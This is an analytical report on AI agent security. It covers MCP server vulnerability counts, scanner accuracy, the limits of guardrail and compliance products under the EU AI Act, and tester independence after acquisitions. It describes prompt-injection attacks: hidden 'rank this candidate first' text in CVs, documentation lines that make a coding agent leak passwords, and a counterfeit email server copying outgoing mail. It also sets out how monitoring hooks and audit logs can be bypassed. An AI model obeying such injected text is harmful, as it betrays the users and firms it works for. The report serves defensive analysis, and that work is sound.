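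This is hard because agents change the text they pass on. In one case, the agent kept rewriting the malicious input into something harmless, and the system needed eight rounds to get a malicious version through. A flaw in the code may therefore be difficult to exploit through an agent even when it would be easy to exploit directly.

Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws across 39,884 repositories, or one for every 376. They looked for only three types: command injection, path traversal and flaws that make a server contact internal machines. They also excluded missing logins and tools designed to run commands, so the count is a minimum for a narrow category of flaws.

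They then compared their system with two existing scanners on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two experts had judged free of those three types of flaw.

| Scanner | Flawed servers flagged (of 130) | Clean servers flagged (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 | 32 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 |

Cisco's scanner missed 73.1% of the flawed servers and wrongly flagged 24.6% of the clean ones. MCPSafetyScanner, an academic tool, missed 63.8% and wrongly flagged 43.1%. Cisco's scanner therefore flagged clean servers almost as often as flawed ones, and MCPSafetyScanner flagged them more often. In this test, a warning from either scanner was nearly useless for identifying servers with these flaws.

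The test favours the new system, which had itself discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers. If it found all of them again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of about 16% instead of the reported 7.7%. Some of the rivals' warnings about "clean" servers may also have been right about problems that the test didn't cover. Sun and colleagues blame Cisco's poor result on its reliance on tool descriptions. The word "metadata" in Enkrypt AI's documentation matters for that reason, although they did not test Enkrypt AI's scanner.

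### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement is about missing authentication, which means that a server doesn't check who is using it. This usually matters little on a server that runs on an employee's own computer and connects only to programs there, but it can be disastrous on a server that anyone can reach over the internet. The accounts firm could reasonably run its email server on a laptop without a separate login, but it should refuse to deal with a bank whose payment server had none. A scanner that reads only the source code may be unable to determine which way the owner will run the server.

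In *Exposed by Design* (2026), independent researcher Nicolás Padilla studied MCP servers on the public internet, where a login matters most. Padilla found 640 in July 2026 and tested 414, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard method for logging in and granting limited access.

Some of the 91.8% used other protection, such as a fixed password-like token, although Padilla found that these tokens were often empty or easy to guess. Only one round of scanning recorded whether servers let users call tools without credentials, and 106 of 464 servers (23%) did. The share of servers with "missing authentication" can therefore be 92% or 23%, depending on the definition.

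After checking the automated results by hand, Padilla registered 68 vulnerabilities. One let an attacker query a database at will, and another let a server reach the internal addresses where cloud providers keep access keys. By the time of the paper, 19 were public. Padilla worked alone and hasn't yet measured how often the automated tests are wrong, so the 68 checked cases are much better evidence than the raw counts.

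The same servers offered 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring a login. Sun and colleagues would have counted none of these as flaws, because such tools are meant to run commands and their study didn't cover logins. Padilla calls them an active threat. Both positions make sense, since Sun and colleagues were looking for coding mistakes, while Padilla wanted to know what a stranger on the internet could do.

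Studies at the other extreme count anything suspicious. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one "weakness" in 191 of the 222 repositories it checked with code analysis tools. (This Kumar is not the one at Enkrypt AI.) A weakness is a pattern that can lead to a vulnerability, such as a missing check on input, but an attacker may have no way to use it. The security company Securin reported vulnerabilities in 70% of 2,518 repositories, close to Enkrypt AI's figure. This agreement is weak support for the rate, because both vendors' scanners may count broadly.

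| Source | What it counted | Share of servers or repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Padilla | No OAuth, on internet-facing servers | 92% |
| *MCP-in-SoS* | Any weakness found by code analysis | 86% |
| Anaconda, 2026 | Any finding by Enkrypt AI's scanner | 73% |
| Securin | Any vulnerability | 70% |
| Enkrypt AI, 2025 | At least one critical finding | 32% |
| Enkrypt AI, 2026 sample | At least one critical finding | 7% |
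| Oliveira and Fiser | Flaws confirmed by hand, missing logins excluded | About 2% |
| Sun and colleagues | Three types of flaw, triggered through an agent | At most 0.3% |

The table uses the recalculated figure for Oliveira and Fiser. The rates fall as the standard of proof rises, from 86% for a suspicious pattern to 0.3% for a working attack. Which rate to use depends on the purpose. A developer improving their code may want to check every suspicious pattern, while a company deciding which servers to ban immediately needs the stronger proof required near the bottom of the table.

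Even flaws that people have checked and published are hard to count. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE list for "MCP" up to February 2026 and found 119 records. Most had nothing to do with AI, because the abbreviation has other meanings in computing. The paper counted 24 flaws, 11 of them in servers and the rest in the programs that connect to servers or the shared code that developers build on. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar search in the same month and got 116 records, but counted 35 flaws in servers, about three times as many.

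These small collections also make MCP flaws look unusually dangerous. He and colleagues found that 21 of their 24 were rated critical or high, while only 5.5% of the findings in Enkrypt AI's sample were critical. This is probably because people tend to publish serious flaws, while a scanner also reports trivial ones. But command injection is the most common type of flaw in both collections, and He and colleagues traced three-quarters of their cases to servers and other programs that failed to check their input. This mistake is old and well understood, and developers can usually avoid it without special knowledge of AI.

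### Do developers fix the flaws?

Shi and colleagues followed 53 confirmed flaws in 45 servers, including some that users had reported on GitHub without a CVE number. Developers who fixed a flaw took 37 days on average. The flaws that remained open had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended. Four of the 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable.

Repairs changed about 204 lines of code on average. Enkrypt AI estimated that the feiskyer server needed about two hours of work, which may be right for that flaw but isn't typical if these averages are a guide. The company also reported in 2025 that more than 1,000 vulnerabilities had been "discovered and fixed" since its private beta, but it didn't list them. Neither Enkrypt AI nor Anaconda has published how many of the 143,000 findings reached a developer.

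It can be hard even to tell whether a flaw in a server on the internet is gone. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers online on 21 July 2026 had disappeared three days later. A developer may have taken a server down to fix it, finished an experiment, or moved the same faulty code to a new address.

Companies that can't wait for a repair can try to stop the agent from triggering the flaw. Shi and colleagues added warnings to tool descriptions and made the agent reconsider each call before sending it. Attacks on the older GPT-4o then succeeded in 0.04% of attempts, down from 56.6%. Reconsidering alone cut the rate to 2.2%. Even a warning about the wrong type of flaw helped, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from having a warning at all, rather than from describing the right flaw. But the experiment used only malicious prompts, so it doesn't show how many legitimate requests an agent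 with these defenses would refuse.

### Do attackers use them?

There is much less evidence about real attacks. Enkrypt AI's 2025 post repeats a claim that the chance of a successful exploit reaches 92% once a company connects about ten MCP plug-ins. VentureBeat attributes the figure to the security company Pynt, which studied 281 servers and put the risk from a single plug-in at 9%. If each plug-in independently carries a 9% risk, the risk from ten is 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%, not 92%. Each plug-in would need a risk of about 22% to reach 92%.

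The 9% is the share of setups that both accept untrusted input, such as email, and expose a powerful function, such as running code. It doesn't measure the chance of an attack. The accounts agent belongs among these setups from its first day of use, whether or not anyone ever attacks it.

Severity scores don't measure the chance of an attack either. The flaw in the feiskyer server scores 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker who reached it could do almost anything. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59377* (2025) also lists an EPSS score, which predicts a chance of about 0.4% that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Such predictions rely on past attacks, and MCP is new, so the real risk could be higher. Still, a company with hundreds of critical findings would do better to start with the servers that strangers can reach than with those that have the highest scores.

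In the best-known real attack, the server's developer added malicious code on purpose instead of exploiting a flaw of this kind. Postmark-mcp, the counterfeit email server, behaved normally until version 1.0.16, when the developer added the single line of code that copied every outgoing email. VentureBeat reported that the security company Koi Security discovered it.

Scanners can also look for malicious code, but they struggle to distinguish it from careless code. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Gemini model marked 1,408 repositories, or 8%, as probably malicious. When staff at VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, looked at some of them, they found demonstrations by security researchers and beginners' projects with no protection, which the model had mistaken for deliberately harmful code.

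Enkrypt AI uses postmark-mcp to argue for its products, but some would have helped more than others. A scan of an earlier version couldn't have found the malicious line, because it hadn't been added yet. A scan of version 1.0.16 might have found it, though Enkrypt AI's example uses a safe copy it made for research, not the original. The gateway would probably have missed the theft, because it checks traffic between the agent and the server, and the server added the extra recipient after the request had passed through. The registry could have helped most if the accounts firm had approved one specific version and refused updates until someone had checked them. However, the firm would then also have had to wait for security fixes.

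## Can such a product make a company comply with AI rules?

Anaconda said in August that Enkrypt AI turns the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act into controls that software enforces automatically, giving companies "verifiable compliance". In their joint post for Anaconda, DeSanto and Agarwal told heads of security and compliance that this would replace "a manual audit exercise you're always chasing".

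Software can help by keeping records, blocking some attacks and holding a decision until a person approves it. Software alone can't make a company comply, because most of the Act's duties require human judgement and the company stays responsible for the result.

### A voluntary framework and a law

NIST published its framework in January 2023 for any organisation that wants to manage the risks of AI. It has four functions:

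- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- Map: work out what a system is for and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test the system and keep monitoring it.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

Enkrypt AI's red-teaming fits under the Measure function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and its guardrails are one way to carry out the Manage function. Govern and Map are mostly work for people. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify companies that follow it, so a vendor's claim to "enforce" it is hard to prove wrong. A customer can still use a contract to require a supplier to follow it.

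The EU AI Act is binding law. A company's duties under it depend partly on its role. The law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describes the two main roles as providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Duties also depend on risk. The Act bans a few practices and sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. For some other systems, companies only have to disclose that people are dealing with AI, and for many they have almost no duties. Separate rules cover the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

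An employer that buys a finished tool for screening job applicants is usually a deployer. It has to follow the instructions, supervise the tool and keep its logs. If the employer builds the tool itself from an open-weight model, it becomes the provider and takes on much heavier duties for design, testing and documentation. Anaconda encourages companies to build their own systems, so some of its customers will have more duties than if they had bought one.

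The accounts agent would probably escape most of this, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### What actually began on 2 August 2026

DeSanto and Agarwal wrote that Enkrypt AI helps companies comply with "critical parts of the EU AI Act (active as of August 2)". They didn't say which parts. Eight days before their post, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The table follows the amended calendar in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

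| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices; duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules above |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
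| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement did begin in August. Chatbots now have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes need labels, and AI-generated content needs marks that software can detect. But a reader of the Anaconda post could easily conclude that a hiring system already had to meet the high-risk rules, when its provider had another 16 months to comply.

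Enkrypt AI's products can do little about most of the rules that did take effect. A filter could add a notice to the accounts agent's emails telling suppliers that an AI wrote them. But it can't write the copyright policy or the training data summary that the Act requires from model makers. It also can't teach employees about AI, a duty that the Digital Omnibus softened so that companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

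The December 2026 ban is a much better fit, because the safeguards it describes for makers of image generators are close to what Enkrypt AI sells. The ban covers AI systems meant to produce the forbidden images, and general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The amendment's final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters among the possible safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, including when users try to get around them. Repeated red-team tests would be natural evidence of that.

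### Rules without finished standards

The EU postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. Both problems also affect a company whose product turns the law into automatic rules.

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no number. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the detail. Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Until then, Enkrypt AI has to decide for itself what much of the law means in practice, and a regulator may read it differently.

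The Commission has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for hiring systems start, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after their release. A company that sets up its monitoring now may therefore have to redo it.

A private vendor's checklist can hardly have more legal force than the EU's own codes of practice, which don't create a presumption of conformity, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that signing the code on transparency gives a company a documented way to show compliance, but companies that don't sign have the same legal duty.

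### A system that screens job applicants

Suppose an employer builds an agent that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. AI used in employment is on the Act's high-risk list, as the National Law Review confirms, so the employer must meet the full set of duties from 2 December 2027. If the employer puts the agent into use before then, those duties won't apply until it significantly changes the agent's design. The employer would have to work out whether switching to a new model counts as such a change.

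| Duty | Can software enforce it? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | No, it can only produce evidence | Identify possible harms and decide which risks are acceptable |
| Data quality | No, it can only produce evidence | Decide whether the data represent the applicants fairly |
| Logging | Yes, almost entirely | Choose what to record |
| Human oversight | It can enforce a pause, but cannot help with the judgement | Understand the ranking and overrule it when it is wrong |
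| Accuracy | No, it can only produce evidence | Define a correct ranking |
| Security | Partly, by blocking some attacks | Fix weaknesses and handle the filter's mistakes |

**Risk management.** The employer has to look for foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, reduce them, and repeat this while the system is in use. Red-teaming can show that an applicant is able to manipulate the ranking. It won't reveal that the agent marks people down for career breaks, which would affect more women than men, unless somebody thinks to test for it. Somebody also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

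The data used to train and test the system must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the employer must check them for bias. Enkrypt AI's AI Data Risk Audit looks for other problems and doesn't check for bias.

Other software could compare the results for different groups. Suppose the agent shortlists 40 of 200 applicants without a disability (20%) and 3 of 30 with one (10%). A program can calculate that the second rate is half the first, and that if each disabled applicant had a 20% chance, three or fewer of the 30 would still be shortlisted about 12% of the time. The difference is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to determine whether the agent discriminates.

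This check needs data on applicants' disabilities, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Digital Omnibus allows a provider to use such data to look for bias only if other data, including artificial data, would not be adequate. The provider must delete the data afterwards and not let "other parties" access it. An employer that uploaded its applicants' health details to an outside testing service could therefore break the law while trying to comply with it. Running the test on its own computers would be safer.

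**Logging.** The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Software does this well, and Enkrypt AI's gateway already records each decision with a reason. These records will show which tools the agent called and what the filter did, but they may not show why the model ranked one applicant above another.

**Human oversight.** A gateway could hold every rejection until a recruiter approves it. A recruiter who approves 300 in an hour spends 12 seconds on each, but the software would still record full compliance with its rule. A regulator would probably find this inadequate, since the Act requires oversight to be effective. This is a realistic risk, as many users of Claude Code stopped paying attention to its approval prompts. The employer also has to choose reviewers with enough training and authority to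 overrule the system, which a filter can't do.

The employer has to define a correct ranking of candidates before anyone can measure the agent's accuracy. If it uses its own past hiring decisions as the standard, the agent will score well by repeating old prejudices. Enkrypt AI's published tests check whether a model gives harmful answers and don't measure how well it picks accountants.

**Security.** High-risk systems have to resist attempts to manipulate them. An applicant could hide "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV, and a guardrail can catch some of these attempts. But it will also make mistakes, and might block a security engineer's CV because it describes work on prompt injection. Unless a person reviews the blocked CVs, the employer would then meet its security duty at the expense of its duty to treat applicants fairly.

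### Reviewing ChatGPT after the fact

The employer may also have an applicant-screening system that it never approved. A recruiter could upload 50 CVs to ChatGPT and ask for the best five. Once the high-risk duties apply, a company that uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose like this can become the tool's provider under the law.

Enkrypt AI's partnership with OpenAI could help detect this but not stop it. Anaconda said the partnership lets companies with ChatGPT Enterprise use Enkrypt AI's "audit, compliance, and guardrail controls". But Enkrypt AI's setup guide, *OpenAI Compliance API Integration*, describes the connection as "Retrospective, not preventive" and explains that it blocks nothing.

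The connection works through OpenAI's Compliance API, an interface that lets a company's other software fetch records of what employees have done. Enkrypt AI uses it to read:

- conversations in ChatGPT, including the text of uploaded files;
- prompts, answers and tool calls in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- messages to and from the company's own custom agents, and their instructions;
- requests to connected apps and the results;
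- activity in ChatGPT's spreadsheet plug-in.

Enkrypt AI then scans the records for prompt injections, personal data and offensive content, and checks them against rules the company has written. If one rule forbids using ChatGPT to rank applicants, the recruiter's request should appear on a dashboard under that rule, with the whole conversation. The recruiter will already have the ranking by then, because records can take up to 30 minutes to become available and Enkrypt AI reads them only when it runs a scan.

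The scan also skips images, so it would miss photographed CVs. OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days, so a company that scanned every two months would miss about half of its employees' activity. A company that needs six months of logs for the AI Act has to download and store them itself.

Enkrypt AI asks only for permission to read data through OpenAI's interface, although OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) lists deleting sensitive data among the interface's uses. Read-only access limits the damage if somebody steals Enkrypt AI's access key, but it leaves every correction to the company's administrators. Enkrypt AI can't block messages in real time inside ChatGPT. It can do so in applications that a company builds itself on OpenAI's models, because the company controls the traffic there.

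### Has the Anthropic version appeared?

Anaconda promised a version for Anthropic's models, but there is no clear sign of it yet. *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (Anthropic, 2026, since updated) lists over 100 companies whose products connect to Anthropic's Compliance API, but not Enkrypt AI or Anaconda. A vendor could be testing a connection privately, so their absence from the list doesn't prove that no such version exists.

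Enkrypt AI has a narrower product for Claude Code. It can block a developer's prompt or a tool request before either runs, but it can only log what the tool returns. It wouldn't have access to a recruiter's conversation in the ordinary Claude app.

Anthropic has made it possible to build something stronger than the ChatGPT version. On 5 August, the day after Anaconda announced the deal, Anthropic introduced real-time checks for business customers (*Inference hooks*, 2026). When an employee sends a message, Anthropic first passes the conversation to a security server run by the customer or its vendor. The server returns "allow" or "deny", and a denied message never reaches the model. Enkrypt AI could use this to stop the recruiter's request before Claude read any CVs.

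These checks have limits too. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks* manual, the server can't remove a name from a message and let the rest through, and it doesn't check images or Claude's final answer. It has five seconds to respond unless the customer changes the setting. If it fails, for example because it is overloaded, Anthropic either blocks every message or lets them all through unchecked, depending on the customer's settings.

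### Who decides whether a system complies?

The provider of a hiring system initially assesses the system itself and signs a declaration that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor, which the authorities must have designated. A report from Enkrypt AI can support the provider's declaration but can't replace it. If an authority later finds a breach, the provider could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

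The best argument for automation is that good records matter more when nobody inspects the system before launch. An auditor who visits once a year sees a sample of old documents, while a weekly test can show when a new model began to fail, so the company can fix it before many applicants are harmed. Dheekonda and colleagues report that their rival product cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours and automatically links each finding to frameworks such as NIST's. They were describing their own company's product, but the time saving is plausible because much of the work is repetitive.

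Enkrypt AI's dashboard for ChatGPT similarly links problems to articles of the AI Act, which can save a compliance team a lot of sorting. However, a link shows only which article a problem relates to, not whether the company complies with that article. If an article has no findings, the system may be sound, the test may have been weak, or nobody may have tested for it. A red-team score used as audit evidence has the same weakness, since it depends on the prompts and on the judge that grades the responses.

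A company should first find out which duties apply to it, which it can do without buying anything. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, points its members to the European Commission's online Compliance Checker. If the company then buys automated monitoring, it also needs people to act on the results. A dashboard that recorded the same violation every week for six months would show a regulator that the company could have known about the problem and did not fix it.

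## Can a security tester stay independent after it is bought?

Enkrypt AI publishes findings about other companies' models and MCP servers. Since August 2026 it has belonged to Anaconda, which distributes models and sells a coding agent, and so has a stake in some of the results. Enkrypt AI can still run honest tests for paying customers. But its public comparisons need outside checks whenever they include Anaconda's products or a competitor's, and Anaconda did not promise any such checks when it announced the acquisition.

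### Who bought whom

Larger companies bought several AI security start-ups in 2025 and 2026. In *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, Maundrill (2026) grouped Anaconda's purchase with Fortinet's purchase of Virtue AI two weeks later, and saw both as signs of a desire for more control over the risks of AI.

| Buyer | Target | Date | Price | Type of buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Announced April 2025 | Undisclosed; press estimate about $500 million | Security vendor |
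| Check Point | Lakera | Completed late 2025 | About $190 million | Security vendor |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Announced March 2026 | Undisclosed | AI laboratory |
| SailPoint | Entro | Announced June 2026 | Undisclosed; press estimate about $200 million | Security vendor |
| Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Announced August 2026 | Undisclosed | Software platform |
| Fortinet | Virtue AI | Announced August 2026 | Undisclosed; "immaterial" to Fortinet | Security vendor |
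| Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Announced October 2026 | Undisclosed | AI laboratory |

Protect AI, Lakera, Promptfoo and Virtue AI sell tests or filters much like Enkrypt AI's. The other two targets, Entro and Opaque, do different work. Entro lists the agents on a company's network, finds insecurely stored access keys and raises an alarm when an agent behaves oddly (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). Opaque uses protections built into computer hardware to keep sensitive data safe while an AI system works on it. Two days after the Opaque deal, another AI laboratory, Cohere, announced its purchase of AISLE (Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*). AISLE finds and repairs software flaws.

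These deals are still a small share of mergers and acquisitions in the security industry. SecurityWeek counted 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

### Why start-ups sell and buyers don't build

A start-up with a good test still has to sell it to large companies, and a team of sixteen can't reach many of them. Anaconda already has about 10,000 large business customers.

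Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, gave a more technical reason in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, writing that the sale would give them more resources and access to research on models and the systems that run them. An outside tester usually sees only a model's answers. Promptfoo had 23 employees, and more than 350,000 developers had used its free, open-source tool. It had raised about $23.4 million, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies is now*, so its investors were also waiting for a return.

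A small tester can also lose its people. In June 2026 Meta hired three of Virtue AI's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other staff (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). Fortinet bought the company less than two months later. Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised Virtue AI on both deals, calls the first an "acqui-hire", meaning that Meta hired the team without buying the company. Virtue AI's customers had chosen an independent tester, but by late August its product belonged to a firewall vendor and three of its founders worked for a company that makes models.

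Buyers mostly gain time. Kovacs's *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI* reports that Fortinet got more than 100 ready-made attack algorithms with the purchase. To write its own, Fortinet would have needed the same kind of specialists Meta was hiring. Fortinet also pointed to a forecast by the research firm Gartner, repeated in Help Net Security's *Fortinet expands AI security portfolio with Virtue AI acquisition*, that sales of products for securing AI systems and agents will rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $16.4 billion in 2030, or about 56% a year. A company that spends two years building a product would miss much of that growth. Forecasts of this kind are often wrong, though, and buyers like to quote the high ones.

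Palo Alto Networks sells Protect AI's technology as part of Prisma AIRS, which passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within four quarters of its general release. In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management called it the fastest-growing product in the company's history. It is unclear how much of that revenue came from Protect AI. Palo Alto Networks launched Prisma AIRS on the day it announced the purchase, so it had already built a first version itself, and it had a large sales force to sell it.

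### Why these prices don't reveal what Anaconda paid

Only one price in the table, Check Point's for Lakera, comes from a buyer, and it is well below the press estimate. Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* put Lakera at $300 million when the companies announced the deal, but Check Point later reported a net cash payment of about $190 million. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because net cash leaves out any payment in shares and subtracts the money Lakera had in the bank. Still, the press figure overstates the cash cost by more than half. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) takes its estimate for Protect AI from the news site GeekWire. That estimate and the one for Entro could be just as far off.

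Funding is an unreliable guide to Enkrypt AI's sale price. Entro had raised about $24 million and reportedly sold for about $200 million, roughly eight times as much. The same multiple of Enkrypt AI's known $2.35 million in funding would be about $20 million. But Virtue AI had raised $30 million, more than Entro, and Fortinet described the price it paid for Virtue AI as immaterial to its business. For a company with billions in revenue, that could still mean tens of millions of dollars, though probably not the $250 million that Entro's multiple would suggest. The founders' departure may have lowered that price. Outsiders don't know how many of Enkrypt AI's staff had other offers or how much the company earned.

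Opaque's figure is no better a guide. OPAQUE (2026) announced a valuation of about $300 million in February, when investors put in $24 million. That valuation applies the price of a small stake with special rights to the whole company, and Anthropic may have paid more or less.

### What Enkrypt AI gains or loses by reporting a flaw

Enkrypt AI had conflicts of interest before the sale. It sold filters, so alarming test results helped its sales, and it depended on OpenAI's cooperation for its ChatGPT product. Anaconda's ownership adds new conflicts, which depend on whose product has the flaw.

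If Enkrypt AI finds a jailbreak that works on a model in Anaconda's catalogue, Anaconda loses little from an honest report. It didn't train the model, so most of the blame falls on whoever did. It can warn customers, remove the model or sell them a guardrail that stops the attack, so it might even profit from an exaggerated report. Anaconda has more to lose from a flaw that makes open-weight models as a whole look worse than closed ones, because its business depends on companies choosing open models. A flaw that appears only in a compressed copy from the catalogue would also be awkward, since the catalogue is supposed to protect customers from bad copies.

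Anaconda benefits when a flaw is found in a rival's product. JFrog has its own model catalogue, and several companies sell coding agents that compete with Kilo. Enkrypt AI could treat these rivals unfairly without inventing any results. If a test showed Kilo failing badly, someone would surely check whether the test was broken, but the same result for a competitor could be used in marketing without that check. After a few years, the published results would favour Anaconda's products even if every employee had been honest.

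But some rivals are also suppliers, which gives Enkrypt AI a reason to be lenient with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both make coding agents, but Enkrypt AI needs access to their systems for its current and promised compliance products. A harsh report about either company could put that access at risk.

Anaconda might not disclose the flaws that Enkrypt AI finds in Anaconda's own products. Suppose Enkrypt AI found that a line hidden in a project's documentation could make Kilo send out a developer's passwords. Anaconda would want to fix that immediately, and having the tester in the same company would help Kilo's users, because the two teams could share code and repair the flaw before attackers knew of it. But Anaconda would have little reason to publish how often the attack had worked, and readers comparing coding agents would not know that this result was missing.

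Selective publication can be very misleading even when every published figure is accurate. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time, and its owner runs five separate tests of 50 prompts each. By chance, the lowest of the five results will average about 5%, so an owner who publishes only that one will report roughly half the true failure rate. Choosing among different prompts and judges would give the owner even more room to understate the failure rate, given how much those choices changed the scores in the CBRN study and in later work on judges.

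Something similar happened with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on people's votes on their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test many versions and publish only the best score.

### Does the kind of owner matter?

A tester owned by an AI laboratory has the most direct conflict of interest, because it can compare its owner's models with competing ones. OpenAI is building Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for running business agents (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo's test results could become more accurate because its team can now see inside OpenAI's models, but those results also concern its owner's main product.

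According to The Next Web, Promptfoo's users included developers at Anthropic and Google. They can keep running the open-source version on their own machines, and Webster and D'Angelo promised to continue supporting many companies' models. But an AI lab would be unwise to upload a list of its unreleased model's weaknesses to a service that a competitor owns.

The new owner's competitors can also cut off a tester's access to their models. Ona, which runs coding agents for businesses, told customers that Anthropic intended to end its access to Anthropic's models and had linked the decision to OpenAI's pending purchase of Ona. Ona moved existing automated jobs to OpenAI's models and advised customers with their own Anthropic accounts to switch as well. This is Ona's account, and Ona is not a tester, but a tester that lost access in the same way could no longer compare the leading models on equal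 terms.

A laboratory that buys a company may not want to keep its product. When Anthropic bought Stainless in May 2026, hundreds of companies were using Stainless's tools to connect software and agents to online services, according to Anthropic (2026). Stainless immediately closed its hosted products to new projects and began winding them down. Anaconda has more reason to keep offering Enkrypt AI's products, because it bought them to sell.

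Security vendors such as Fortinet and Check Point don't sell leading models, so they have little reason to favour one laboratory over another. But vendors that sell filters benefit when every model looks unsafe and their own filters look good, which biases them towards finding danger in general. Outside tests can correct for this. For example, *BELLS-O* found that Lakera Guard, by then a Check Point product, raised many false alarms.

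Anaconda has some conflict of interest both as a seller of filters and as a supplier of the models and agents those filters are supposed to check. Its conflict over models is milder than OpenAI's because it only distributes them, but its conflict over Kilo is about as direct as OpenAI's over Codex.

### What Anaconda can say in reply

Anaconda calls Enkrypt AI "vendor-neutral and cloud-agnostic". In context this seems to mean only that the product works with any company's models on any cloud. That compatibility doesn't guarantee fairness, because a test can run on every coding agent on the market and still consist mainly of attacks that its owner's agent happens to resist.

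Anaconda doesn't compete in frontier models, the most capable ones, so it has no obvious favourite between GPT and Claude. An Enkrypt AI comparison of the two would therefore deserve more trust than one from OpenAI or Anthropic. That trust shouldn't extend to comparisons of open with closed models, or of Kilo with Claude Code.

Customers can also run the tests themselves, which is a good solution for private testing. An accounting firm, for example, wants to know whether its AI agent will pay a fraudster. Enkrypt AI wants the firm to find out too, because a customer who loses money after a clean report is unlikely to renew. Press officers have no part in these results, and the firm can repeat the test whenever it likes.

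But the firm would be repeating the same test, with the same gaps. If it built its agent in Kilo, took the model from Anaconda's catalogue and filtered the traffic with Enkrypt AI's guardrails, one company would have supplied, tested and protected the whole system. A mistaken assumption about how invoices arrive could then affect the agent, the tests and the guardrails.

The simplest remedy is to use a second tester with a different owner. Promptfoo's open-source version is free, and OpenAI has no more reason to go easy on Kilo than Anaconda has to go easy on Codex. Two biased testers with opposite interests can be more useful than one that promises to be neutral, as long as the customer closely examines where their results differ.

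### Auditors, rating agencies and polluters

Other industries have faced this problem for much longer. Companies pay their auditors, but most countries forbid auditors to own part of a client or belong to it. Payment can also threaten an auditor's independence. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and in 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors in the United States from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

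By these standards Enkrypt AI can't act as an outside auditor of Anaconda. It is closer to an internal audit department, which finds problems early and is well worth having. Buyers of Kilo shouldn't accept its approval in place of an outside audit, just as investors don't accept an internal audit department's.

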